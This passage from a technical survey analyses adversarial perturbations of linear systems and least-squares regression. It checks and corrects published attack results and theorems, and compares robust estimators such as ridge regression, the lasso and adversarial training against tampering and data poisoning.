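The attacker can change only A, and the budget ε limits the absolute size of the change E, not its size as a fraction of ‖A‖. The error-maximizing attack looks for the E that makes the altered solution x̂ predict the test data as badly as possible, so it requires access to the test data, whereas the κ-maximizing attack needs only A. Liu and colleagues searched for both changes with sequential least squares programming, a general-purpose method that improves E step by step but can stop at a change that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall.

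For the direct solver, which solves the normal equations, the training matrix is 6×3 and the test matrix A_t is 9×3. The test readings are A_t x, where x is the solution for the unaltered data, so the test error is zero without an attack and ‖A_t(x̂ − x)‖ with one.

| Budget ε | Test error, error-maximizing | Test error, κ-maximizing | Change in x, error-maximizing | Change in x, κ-maximizing | κ after κ-maximizing |
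|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.83 | 0.57 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 18.2 | 5.8 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 99.8 | 34.7 | 28.9% | 11.2% | 2.71 |
| 1.0 | 74.3 | 105.9 | 26.8% | 34.4% | 4.35 |

The κ-maximizing attack causes about a third of the other attack's error at the first three budgets, and more only at the last. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that it causes a significantly higher error at every budget.

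Even that reversal occurs only because the search missed the worst change at a budget of 1.0. An attacker with that budget can always use the change found with a budget of 0.5, so the largest possible error cannot fall from 99.8 to 74.3. The attacker could also have used the κ-maximizing change, which has the same size and gives an error of 105.9.

The normal equations square κ, which magnifies the solver's rounding errors but not the attacker's change. The squaring therefore doesn't explain the supposed advantage of maximizing κ, although the paper says it does. Here κ² is at most 19, so a double-precision calculation loses one or two of its 16 digits, and any accurate solver would have returned practically the same x̂.

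### What the optimizer missed

The reported values of κ are enough to check the search against theory. An earlier section gave the largest κ for a budget in the spectral norm. With a Frobenius budget, the attacker lowers σₙ by α and raises σ₁ by β, where α² + β² ≤ ε². The largest condition number κ̂ that the attacker can reach then satisfies

κ̂σₙ − σ₁ = ε√(κ̂² + 1).

The results for the two smallest budgets imply σ₁ ≈ 3.55 and σ₃ ≈ 1.84. With these values, the formula predicts a κ̂ of 2.712 for a budget of 0.5 and 4.349 for a budget of 1.0. The reported values are 2.7119 and 4.3493, so the search found the largest κ every time.

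The κ-maximizing change did little harm because of the direction of x. It enlarges the component of x along v₃ and slightly shrinks the component along v₁. The reported movements are consistent with a solution that lies mostly along v₁, with a component along v₃ of only about 30% of the solution's length. At a budget of 1.0, the change multiplies this small component by 2.1.

The rank-one change from the theory of square systems, E = −εu₃xᵀ/‖x‖, uses the whole length of x instead, and it has the same effect in least squares. With a budget of 1.0 it would move x by

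1/(1.84 − 0.30) ≈ 65%,

nearly twice as far as the κ-maximizing change. The reported test errors also imply that A_t stretches v₃ by a factor of about 3.1, which gives this attack a test error of nearly 200. At the three smaller budgets, the error-maximizing attack moved x between 91% and 98% as far as the rank-one change would have. At 1.0 it moved x only 41% as far.

If the training data fit a linear formula exactly, as data from the generator used here do by default, a random change of size 0.01 to the 18 entries of A typically moves x by between 0.16% and 0.19%. (We give a range because the results do not determine σ₂.) The κ-maximizing attack moved x by 0.19%, and the error-maximizing attack moved it by 0.51%. So at small budgets, an attacker who maximized κ for this regression would have done about as much damage as random error. If the fit were not exact, random changes would do more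 damage, and the κ-maximizing attack would look even weaker by comparison.

### Iterative solvers

For the iterative solvers, Liu and colleagues used a sparse, symmetric, strictly diagonally dominant 20×20 matrix. They tried budgets from 0.4 to 2.0 and reported detailed results for 0.8 and 2.0. The error-maximizing attack changed the solution by 24% at a budget of 0.8 and by 103% at 2.0, and the κ-maximizing attack changed it by 9% and 47%.

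All six iterative solvers returned the same altered solution, to every printed digit, and a direct solver would have returned it too. The paper suggests that iterative solvers are more vulnerable to the error-maximizing attack because they use the residual to refine x, but the apparent contrast with direct solvers comes from comparing different data sets and from the failed search at a budget of 1.0.

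The test errors in this experiment are hard to interpret. According to the description of the test data, they should be zero without an attack, but they start at 2.08, which is 85% of the length of the vector of test readings. That length is about 2.45, which is typical for a vector of 20 random numbers between 0 and 1, so the test readings may have been unrelated to A.

The solvers did differ in how many steps they needed:

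| Solver | No attack | Error-maximizing, ε = 0.8 | κ-maximizing, ε = 0.8 | Error-maximizing, ε = 2.0 | κ-maximizing, ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 106 | 124 | 197 | 398 | 910 |
| Conjugate gradients | 14 | 19 | 14 | 29 | 17 |
| GMRES | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 |

Gradient descent repeatedly moves x in the direction that reduces the squared residual fastest. The number of steps it needs grows roughly as κ², so an attacker who wants to slow it down has good reason to maximize κ. The increase from 106 to 910 steps suggests that κ roughly tripled.

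The method of conjugate gradients uses more effective search directions but is designed for symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues. Without rounding errors, it needs at most 20 steps for such a matrix with 20 unknowns, but the error-maximizing attack raised the count to 29. Liu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the starting residual, which the attack aligned more closely with the directions of the smallest eigenvalues. Loss of symmetry may be another cause, because the most harmful change for a particular b usually isn't symmetric, whereas the κ-maximizing change to a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues is.

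GMRES (generalized minimal residual) finds the smallest residual within a set of directions that grows by one at each step. Liu and colleagues see its steady step count as a sign of robustness. However, GMRES can't need more than 20 steps for 20 unknowns, so an attack could add only a few. A much larger matrix would be a better test.

Of the other three solvers, the Jacobi method went from 32 steps to as many as 84, and Gauss–Seidel from 12 to 43. Successive over-relaxation matched Gauss–Seidel in every reported number. It is identical to Gauss–Seidel when the relaxation factor is 1, so it was probably not a separate test.

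Liu and colleagues tried preconditioning as a defence, which uses an approximate factorization of the matrix that is quick to compute to make the system easier to solve. Preconditioning substantially reduced the slowdown, but it can't undo the attack on x, because the preconditioned system has the same solution as the altered one.

### The bound for square systems

Liu and colleagues also compared the attacks with the usual bound for square systems, which in absolute terms is ε‖A⁻¹‖/(1 − ε‖A⁻¹‖). For each of four budgets between 0.010 and 0.013, they used 100 random 3×3 systems with κ of at most 100. On average, the error-maximizing attack moved x by 47% to 74% of the average bound, and the κ-maximizing attack moved it by 22% to 44%.

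A rank-one change nearly attains the bound when κε/‖A‖ is small, so the smaller movements under the two attacks do not show that the bound is loose. The attacks fell short of the largest movement partly because they were designed for other goals.

The averages are also unstable, because a few nearly singular matrices can dominate them. When the budget rose from 0.010 to 0.011, the average bound for the error-maximizing attack rose by 52%, and at 0.012 it fell again. At equal budgets, the average bound differs between the two attacks even though it depends only on A and ε. The attacks must have been tested on different random matrices, which makes them harder to compare.

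The paper uses a statistical test to reject the hypothesis that the average error exceeds the average bound, with p-values between 0.00002 and 0.037. But the bound is a theorem and holds for each system separately. If a programming error made a few systems violate it, a comparison of averages would not reveal them. The ratio of movement to bound for each system would have been more informative.

### Three theorems that need correction

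In the paper's first theorem, if an attack multiplies σ₁ by α, the number of gradient descent steps that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(2 − α²). The theorem allows any α between 1 and √(2/γ), where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.5, this range includes α = 1.5, for which the formula gives a negative number of steps.

A more important weakness is that the theorem accounts only for σ₁, while the κ-maximizing attack works mainly by lowering σₙ. In the 6×3 regression, the attack with a budget of 1.0 raises σ₁ by 6% and lowers σ₃ by 53%. The 6% rise would increase the guaranteed number of steps by only about 15%.

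Another theorem gives a lower limit on how far x must move if the attacker changes b by at least η and A by at most ε:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≥ η/(‖A‖(1 + ε‖A⁻¹‖)).

The theorem is false. Adding 0.1 to both the coefficient and the right-hand side of 1·x = 1 gives 1.1x = 1.1. The theorem implies that x must change by at least 0.09, but x stays at 1 because the two changes cancel.

A correct version follows from (A + E)(x̂ − x) = f − Ex:

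‖x̂ − x‖ ≥ (‖f‖ − ε‖x‖)/(‖A‖ + ε).

It guarantees some movement only when the change to b is too large for the change to A to cancel. Neither version is useful for the paper's own attacks, which don't change b. Liu and colleagues also say that the divergence increases with ε and with worse conditioning, but their formula decreases as ε or ‖A⁻¹‖ grows.

The remaining theorem contains the correct bound on x for square systems, and adds a bound on the predictions for the training rows:

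‖A(x̂ − x)‖ ≤ εκ‖x‖/(1 − ε‖A⁻¹‖).

The printed bound is true but has an unnecessary factor of κ. Since A(x̂ − x) = −Ex̂, the predictions can change by at most ε‖x̂‖, and ‖x̂‖ is at most ‖x‖/(1 − ε‖A⁻¹‖). For a matrix with κ = 100, the printed bound is therefore 100 times higher than necessary. An exact fit largely protects these predictions from poor conditioning, although the printed bound would imply that they are fragile.

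### Making a solver fail

An attacker may also want the solver to return no answer. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on neural networks whose last layer solves an optimization problem with the constraint Ax = b. The network computes A from its input, such as a photograph of a traffic sign, so the attacker can change A only by changing the input. The attack succeeds if A becomes so close to singular that the solver returns undefined values.

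They compared three ways of searching for such an input, in two tests with synthetic data, one with Sudoku puzzles and one with speed planning for a self-driving car:

- Aiming for a copy of A with one row or column set to zero succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts.
- Raising κ step by step succeeded in 85% of attempts in one synthetic test and 53% with the puzzles, but never in the other two tests.
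- Aiming for the nearest singular matrix, which differs from A by only σₙ in norm, succeeded in at most 7% of attempts.

The last result is surprising, since the nearest singular matrix should be the easiest to reach. Wong and colleagues explain that rounding errors made their computed version of it slightly nonsingular, while a matrix with a row of zeros is exactly singular. Attempts to raise κ often stalled at a high value that still didn't make the solver fail. The smallest change in theory was therefore not the easiest to produce through a network with limited precision.

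Wong and colleagues also prove that the minimum value of the objective can become arbitrarily large while A stays well-conditioned. The solution of a linear system can too. Dividing every entry of A by 1,000 is a large change to A, and it multiplies x by 1,000 but leaves κ unchanged. So we cannot tell from κ whether an attacker has moved the solution.

Their defence computes the singular values and raises the smallest ones until κ is below a chosen limit B. With limits from 2 to 200, none of the attacks made the solver fail. However, the relative error of the defended solution is only guaranteed to be at most κ/B, where κ is the value for the original matrix. If that matrix is almost singular, the solver still returns a result, but it may be far from a solution of the original equations.

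### Predicting which images are easy to attack

In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) tested whether a condition number predicts how large an attack on an image classifier has to be. Their classifier is a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels and is right 97% of the time. It has ten outputs, one for each digit, and chooses the digit with the largest output.

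Let z be the vector of pixel values, F(z) the outputs and J the matrix of partial derivatives of F. The relative condition number for that image is

‖J‖‖z‖/‖F(z)‖.

For each of 1,000 correctly classified images, Beerens and Higham searched for the smallest change that makes the network classify the image as a different digit. The size of this change is a kind of backward error. They replaced the network with its linear approximation, took a small step towards the solution of the resulting least-squares problem, and repeated this about 30 times for each wrong digit.

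Images with a higher condition number generally needed smaller attacks, but the correlation was only −0.52. In a linear fit, the condition number would explain about 27% of the variation in attack size. Beerens and Higham also tried attacks that change each pixel in proportion to its own value, which leaves the black background untouched. Using a condition number suited to such changes, they found correlations of −0.33 and −0.34 for two versions of the attack. They suggest that these attacks have to be larger, which makes the linear approximation less accurate.

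Part of the difficulty is measuring attack size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that step-by-step attacks like these give only an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful change. A poor search makes an image look safer than it is, as the failed search at a budget of 1.0 did for the 6×3 regression. For linear least squares, Waldén and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by giving the smallest change exactly.

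But even exact measurements would probably not give a strong correlation, because sensitivity is only half of what determines the size of an attack. The attacker also has to close the gap between the largest output and the second largest, known as the margin. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives a guarantee that includes both. If L is the most by which the network can stretch any change to its input, its decision stays the same for every change of length up to

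margin/(√2 L).

Two images with the same sensitivity can therefore need attacks of very different sizes, if the network's top two class scores are far apart for one image and close together for the other. Similarly, the size of the data change needed to produce a chosen least-squares solution depends on both the sensitivity matrix and how far x has to move.

The margin alone is a good predictor for many networks. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) examined 32 classifiers of small colour photographs, all trained to resist attacks. For each classifier, they compared the margins of 10,000 test images with the sizes of the smallest attacks they could find, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the classifiers.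 For the other two, it was 0.28 and 0.43.

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Beerens and Higham, who used an ordinary correlation and a network that was not trained to resist attacks. If their two quantities were jointly normal, a correlation of −0.52 would correspond to a rank correlation of about −0.35. The margin therefore seems the better predictor, at least for networks trained to resist attacks.

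Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the margin works well when a network stretches changes towards the decision boundary by about the same factor for every image, because the margin then determines which images are easiest to attack. They also note that a limit on L does not guarantee this. A network within the limit can still stretch changes far less for some images than for others, so an image with a small margin may be harder to attack than one with a large margin.

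Some researchers try to make networks more robust by controlling κ. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) argues that limiting the condition numbers of a network's weight matrices lowers the upper bound on the network's response to adversarial noise. For a single matrix, this is true of the relative response, which is at most κ times the relative change in the input. The absolute response is at most σ₁ times the absolute change, so multiplying the matrix by 10 makes this bound ten times larger without changing κ.

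## Estimators designed for the worst case

Ordinary least squares chooses the x that best fits the recorded data. A defender who distrusts the data can instead choose the x that fits best under the worst change of a given size. This leads to ridge regression and the lasso, two standard methods that penalize large coefficients. Their guarantee covers the fit, but an attacker who alters the data before the defender computes x can sometimes still get the solution they want.

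### The largest residual an attacker can cause

Choose any x and keep it fixed. Let ρ now be the attacker's budget for a joint change, so that ‖E‖_F² + ‖f‖² ≤ ρ². After the change, x leaves the residual

b + f − (A + E)x = r + (f − Ex).

The vector f − Ex is the product of the matrix (E, f), whose Frobenius norm is at most ρ, and the vector (−x, 1), whose length is √(‖x‖² + 1). So f − Ex has length at most ρ√(‖x‖² + 1). The attacker can reach this length, with f − Ex pointing along r, by choosing

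E = −ρrxᵀ/(‖r‖√(‖x‖² + 1)) and f = ρr/(‖r‖√(‖x‖² + 1)).

The largest possible residual norm is therefore

‖b − Ax‖ + ρ√(‖x‖² + 1).

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, proposed choosing the x that minimizes this quantity. The second term penalizes long solutions, because a change in A does more harm to the fit when x is long. If the minimizer leaves a nonzero residual, setting the derivative to zero gives

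(AᵀA + λI)x = Aᵀb, where λ = ρ‖r‖/√(‖x‖² + 1).

This is the equation for ridge regression, also known as Tikhonov regularization, which minimizes ‖b − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖². Here the budget determines λ, whereas people often choose it by trying several values on held-out data. El Ghaoui and Lebret's algorithm takes about as much work as one singular value decomposition of A.

In the same year, Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues solved a similar problem in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (1997) and contrasted their method with total least squares. The total least squares solution usually satisfies the ridge equation with a negative λ, so it is longer than the ordinary least-squares solution, whereas a worst-case solution would be shorter.

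Random errors also lead to a ridge penalty, but a much smaller one. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, distinguish minimizing the worst residual from minimizing the average one. If the entries of E are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average squared residual is ‖b − Ax‖² + ms²‖x‖², so λ = ms². In the regression with 10,000 rows and two correlated columns, random errors of total norm 1 give λ = 0.5, while a worst-case budget of 1 gives λ ≈ 57. As this gap suggests, *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) finds the worst-case methods usually unsatisfactory on average.

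### Budgets for columns and for rows

A different kind of budget gives a different penalty. Suppose the attacker can change column i of A by a vector of length at most cᵢ, and b is fixed. For a given x, the worst change to every column points along r, with the sign opposite to that of xᵢ. All these changes lengthen the residual in the same direction, so its largest norm is

‖b − Ax‖ + c₁|x₁| + … + cₙ|xₙ|.

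Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved this in *Robust Regression and Lasso* and showed that with equal cᵢ the estimator is the lasso, except that the lasso usually squares the first term, which changes the size of the penalty. The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Xu and colleagues explain that a column gets no weight if an attacker could make it useless for the fit with an allowed change. With equal budgets c, this happens whenever the column's component in the space spanned by b and the columns in use has length at most c.

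In the 3×2 example with b = (1, 0, 1) and solution (1, 0), an attacker can put 0.001 in the third row and second column of A. The second column is then (0, 0.01, 0.001), and its component in the space spanned by the first column and b has length 0.001. With c = 0.001, the robust solution is (0.999, 0), which almost completely undoes the attack. But this depends on the original x₂ being zero. If the true data were b = (1, 0.1, 1) with the second column unaltered, the least-squares value of x₂ would be 10, and the same estimator would still return zero. A column change of size 0.001 is enough to account for that coefficient, so a defender who allows for such changes has no reason to trust it.

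Adversarial training, a common defence for neural networks, fits a model to the worst altered versions of the training rows. For linear regression, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, let the attacker move each row aᵢ of A by up to δ. The best attack on a fixed x pushes each prediction away from its reading by δ‖x‖, so the defender minimizes the sum of

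(|bᵢ − aᵢᵀx| + δ‖x‖)²

over all rows. If the budget instead limits each entry of the row, the sum of the |xⱼ| replaces ‖x‖ and the method resembles the lasso. On data from 442 diabetes patients, the two gave almost indistinguishable coefficients as the penalty varied.

The resemblance to ridge regression and the lasso has limits. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero without reaching it, but adversarial training returns x = 0 once δ is at least ‖Aᵀb‖/Σ|bᵢ|. In the large regression, this threshold is about 1.6 if the readings are normally distributed. A typical row has length 1.4, so an attacker with that budget could replace the rows with almost anything. When there are more unknowns than rows and many solutions fit exactly, adversarial training returns the shortest exact solution for every δ below some threshold, while ridge regression only approaches that solution as λ goes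 to zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues also found that, when the budget limits each entry, a good choice of δ does not depend on how noisy the readings are. This is a practical advantage over the lasso, where a good penalty does depend on the noise. However, the δ that worked best against an attack was not always equal to the attacker's budget.

Stochastic gradient descent, which updates x after each new row, can also solve the adversarial problem. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, shows that for normally distributed data, if the method converges, it converges to a ridge solution. The effective penalty depends on the ratio of ‖x‖ to the typical prediction error, but both of these also depend on the penalty, so one has to solve for all three together.

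### What a ridge penalty does to the sensitivity

Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with n extra rows of data, which form the matrix √λ I and have readings of zero. The longer matrix has singular values √(σᵢ² + λ). Because the attacker cannot alter the added rows, no change to A, however large, can make the longer matrix rank deficient.

Differentiating the ridge equation as before gives the first-order change

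x̂ − x ≈ (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹(Eᵀr − AᵀEx + Aᵀf).

Along vₙ, the residual term is now at most ‖E‖‖r‖/(σₙ² + λ), down from ‖E‖‖r‖/σₙ². In the other two terms, σₙ/(σₙ² + λ) replaces 1/σₙ. The condition number of the matrix in the equation falls from κ² to (σ₁² + λ)/(σₙ² + λ). In the 3×2 example with λ = 0.01, it falls from 10,000 to 100.

But the penalty also biases the estimate, even without an attack. It multiplies the component of x along vᵢ by σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ), so it shrinks the most sensitive components the most. The table shows both effects for a change of 0.001 to the entry in row 3, column 2 of the 3×2 example.

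| λ | First coefficient | Shift in second coefficient | Share of a genuine second coefficient kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.9 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 1% |

With λ = 0.01, the attack does 100 times less damage and the first coefficient shrinks by only 1%. The second coefficient was zero before the attack, so shrinking it adds no error here. If it had been 10, the ridge estimate would have been 0.099, almost exactly the same as the estimate after the attack.

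The compromise is less drastic in the large regression. With λ = 100, the worst amplification for changes in A falls from 1.01 to about 0.5. The coefficients change from (1.2, 0.8) to about (1.09, 0.90), so their difference halves while their sum hardly changes.

As long as the columns stay correlated, this bias raises the mean squared prediction error by only 0.0003, compared with a noise variance of 1. Finocchio and Krivobokova (2026), in *On identification in ill-posed linear regression*, consider giving up weak directions altogether, and suggest keeping only those for which the condition number stays below about 10. This regression has κ = 14, so their rule would keep the sum of the coefficients and discard the difference, which means replacing both coefficients by their average. For two columns with variance 1 and correlation c, this raises the squared prediction error by (1 − c)(x₁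 − x₂)²/2, which is 0.0008 here. If the columns were uncorrelated in later data, the increase would be 0.08, a hundred times as large.

### Fixing x before or after the attack

The min-max estimators come from a game in which the defender chooses x first and the attacker then changes the data. The defender's loss measures how badly x fits the changed data. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) describes adversarial training in this way. The game is a reasonable description of tampering with the inputs of a finished model. In data poisoning, the attacker moves first and the defender fits x to the altered data.

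The two games can have different worst changes. For the 3×2 example with b fixed, the attacker who moves second does the most damage with E proportional to −rxᵀ, which puts −0.001 in the third row and first column. This raises the residual norm from 1 to 1.001, and refitting would move x₁ by only 0.001. The poisoner puts 0.001 in the third row and second column. This doesn't change the residual of the original solution, because x₂ = 0, but refitting moves x₂ to 9.9.

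One guarantee does carry over to poisoning. If the altered data are within ρ of the original data, then the original data are also within ρ of the altered data. So for any x̂ that the defender chooses,

‖b − Ax̂‖ ≤ ‖(b + f) − (A + E)x̂‖ + ρ√(‖x̂‖² + 1).

The defender can compute the right side, and El Ghaoui and Lebret's estimator minimizes it. This limits how badly x̂ fits the original data, but x̂ may still be far from the original solution.

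The square system with A = diag(1, 0.01) and b = (1, 0) shows how little the guarantee may help. An attacker could replace its solution (1, 0) by (1, 1) with a change of size 0.0071. Suppose the defender knows this budget and minimizes the worst-case residual for the altered system. The minimizer is still exactly (1, 1), with a worst-case residual of 0.0122, compared with 0.0150 for the original solution. The guarantee holds, since (1, 1) leaves a residual of 0.01 in the original system, but the attacker still gets the solution they wanted. In the poisoned 3×2 example, the same estimator with ρ = 0.001 does better, returning a second coefficient of about 1.9 instead of 9.9.

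A ridge penalty that the defender fixes in advance gives a stronger guarantee against poisoning. If b is unaltered and r̂ = b − (A + E)x̂, the two ridge equations give the exact identity

x̂ − x = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹(Eᵀr̂ − AᵀEx̂).

Since σ/(σ² + λ) is never more than 1/(2√λ), it follows that

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖E‖(‖r̂‖/λ + ‖x̂‖/(2√λ)).

This bound holds for changes of any size and, unlike the earlier bound from the altered data, does not require the defender to estimate σₙ. For the 3×2 example with λ = 0.01 and ‖E‖ = 0.001, the bound is 0.105 and x moves by 0.099. The same inequality implies that ‖x̂‖ is at most ‖b‖/(2√λ), whatever the attacker does to A. In the large regression with λ = 100, this limit is about 11. The bound on the change in x does not include the bias from ridge regression, because x here is the ridge solution for the unaltered data.

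The lasso has no comparable stability when the defender refits. Xu and colleagues prove this with a data set that contains two copies of every column. An extra row has zeros in the first set of copies, nonzero entries in the second, and a reading of zero. With this row, the lasso can put all the weight on the first set. If someone deletes the row, the lasso can move all the weight to the second set, and its prediction for the deleted row may be badly wrong. The proof relies on a tie between the copies, but scaling up the second set slightly would break the tie and leave nearly the same jump. They also cite a result that, for ridge regression on bounded data, the effect of deleting any one row shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

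Neither penalty stops an attacker who can add rows of any length. One added row can force the ridge solution to any value, and in the large regression with λ = 100, the row only has to be about 1.4 times as long as without the penalty to move the solution along v₂. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025), which extends adversarial training to nonlinear models, also addresses small perturbations and leaves outliers to other methods.

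### The cost in accuracy on clean data

The most precise results on what robustness costs are for attacks on a finished model. Javanmard and colleagues assume that the columns are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and that the readings come from true coefficients x* plus noise of variance s². The clean error, meaning the mean squared error on new unaltered rows, is then C = s² + ‖x − x*‖². If an attacker can move each new row by up to ε, the error becomes

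C + ε²‖x‖² + 2√(2/π) ε‖x‖√C.

The best x for any compromise between these two errors is x* multiplied by a factor below 1. One of their examples has ε = 0.5, with signal and noise of equal strength. After rescaling so that s = ‖x*‖ = 1, the formulas give the following errors.

| Choice of x | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| x* | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8x* (ridge with λ = ε²) | 1.04 | 1.85 |
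| 0.52x* (best under attack) | 1.23 | 1.76 |

With 1,000 columns, a row has length about 32, so the attacker changes it by only 1.6%, but this doubles the error of a model with the true coefficients. The most robust model reduces the error under attack by 14% but has a 23% higher clean error. More data would not remove this tradeoff, because the table was calculated for a defender who knows x*. A random change of the same length would add only about 0.00025 to the error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the increase in clean error needed to withstand most perturbations vanishes as the number of columns grows, while the increase needed to withstand all of them does not.

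Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when data are scarce. Javanmard and colleagues found that a moderate budget lowered the clean error when there were fewer rows than unknowns, because the penalty also reduces overfitting. With ten rows per unknown, adversarial training gave almost no improvement, and the clean error soon rose as the budget grew.

The middle row of the table uses a rule from Dohmatob and Scetbon's *Robust Linear Regression* (2023). They prove that ridge regression with λ = ε² comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error under attack, for any correlations between the columns. This λ assumes the squared errors are averaged over rows; if they are summed over m rows, the penalty is mε². In this example, the rule achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement and increases clean error by 4%.

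They also show that the conflict depends on how the true coefficients are spread across the principal directions. Suppose the variance of the data along the k-th principal direction falls as a power of k, and the squared coefficient along it falls as 1/k^q. If q is above 1, ‖x*‖ stays bounded as the number of directions grows, and an accurate model can also be robust to small attacks. If q is 1 or less, ‖x*‖ grows without limit, although the low-variance directions contribute little to the predictions. A model very close to x* is then fragile, and the defender has to shrink the coefficients in those directions and accept some error on clean data.
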